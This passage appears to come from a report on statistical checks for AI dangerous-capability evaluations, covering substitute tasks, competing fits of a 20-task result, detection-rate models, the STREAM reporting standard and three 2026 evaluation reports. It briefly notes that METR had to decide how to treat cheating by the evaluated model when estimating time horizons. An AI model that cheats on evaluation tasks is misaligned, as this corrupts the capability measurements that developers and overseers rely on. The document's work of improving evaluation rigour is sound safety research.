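Analysts could predict how much common attacks will increase, record the prediction, and compare it with later incidents. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, though, because defences and reporting also change.

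Trials have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks for ethical reasons, which creates a further gap. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first testing whether performance on a substitute predicts performance on other, similar tasks. Their example threshold is an R² above 0.25 on new data. At that threshold, the substitute would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained, which would be a large source of error in a risk estimate. They also propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, so that each new AI system doesn't need its own trial. There are only a handful of trials to fit such a model to, so hardly any results would be left for a held-out check.

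### Checks aimed at a decision

A decision often depends only on whether some quantity is above or below a threshold, and rarely requires the whole risk estimate to be accurate. Evaluators can therefore focus their checks on the threshold comparison.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if an attacker could use an AI system to complete at least half of a certain class of tasks. Evaluators run 20 such tasks five times each, and the system succeeds at least once on seven of them. They fit a beta-binomial model and a second model, which assumes that some tasks are impossible for the system and that the rest share one success rate. In the second model's best fit, 38% of tasks are solvable, with a success rate of 39% per run.

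| Successes in five runs | Real tasks | Beta-binomial | Solvable or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both models fit the results well. For an attacker who makes five attempts at each task, they predict at least one success on 36% and 35% of tasks, both below the threshold. For an attacker who makes 50 attempts, the beta-binomial predicts 66%, which is above the threshold, and the other model predicts 38%, which is still below it. The same data therefore support opposite decisions depending on the model, and an evaluator who reported only one fit would hide this.

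The disagreement also helps evaluators choose which runs to do next. If they run the 13 failed tasks another 20 times each, the beta-binomial predicts successes on four or five of them, while the other model predicts successes on fewer than one. At the best-fitting values, the probability of no successes is about 0.4% under the beta-binomial, and the probability of successes on four or more tasks is about 0.3% under the other model. More runs on the seven tasks already solved would be much less useful.

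Agreement between best estimates isn't quite enough even for the attacker with five attempts. With a uniform prior on the share of such tasks that the system can solve within five attempts, solving seven out of 20 leaves a 9% probability that the true share is above one half. Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the harm from each kind of error. If missing a real danger would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise argue that missed dangers usually do more harm than false alarms in this field. A useful report would therefore give the probability of crossing the threshold under every statistical model that passed the checks, and state whether all of them lead to the same decision.

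The tasks themselves need to be near the threshold too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, present a theoretical model in which danger lies on a single scale and an evaluation reports the highest level it detects. If a system's true level y_t is above a threshold y*, the probability of detecting this is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

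where r(u) measures how sensitive the tests are at level u. If the integral is 0.5, the evaluation detects the crossing 39% of the time, and doubling the sensitivity raises this to 63%. With no tests between the threshold and the system's true level, the probability is zero. Evaluators could extrapolate from easier tasks instead, but they would have no results near the threshold with which to check the extrapolation.

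### What evaluation reports disclose

Readers can judge such a check only if the report describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under this standard, developers should report the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty of the results, the exact version of the AI system, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques. They should also state which results would indicate a dangerous capability or rule one out, and what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

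STREAM's summary checklist has no item on whether a statistical model fits the results. A developer could satisfy the item on uncertainty by reporting an interval based on a single success rate, even if the model behind that interval fits as badly as it did in the ten-task example. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation.

Three evaluation reports from 2026 disclose much of what STREAM recommends. In its account of Zero Energy, AISI gives the outcomes of the runs and reports that cyber safeguards were off and that there was an error in the starting position. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra distinguishes versions with different safeguards and explains that its knowledge scores exclude refused questions. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a time horizon for each of three ways of treating cheating, and warns that none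 of these estimates is robust.

These details help readers interpret the scores, but none of them is a predictive check. The lack of one hardly matters for Zero Energy, because identical outcomes on one network leave almost nothing to check. It matters more for METR's horizons, which depend on a fitted curve. METR had tested that curve on held-out task families three months earlier, but with results from other AI systems.

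Lack of time and access may be part of the reason. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have days rather than weeks to test a model. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can test only the public version may also face request limits, which can leave them with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

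The checks take little extra time once the runs exist, and evaluators can report them in response to STREAM's request for conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong. In the 20-task example, evaluators who believed most of the failed tasks were impossible could state, before the additional runs, that new successes on four or more of those tasks would count against that belief.
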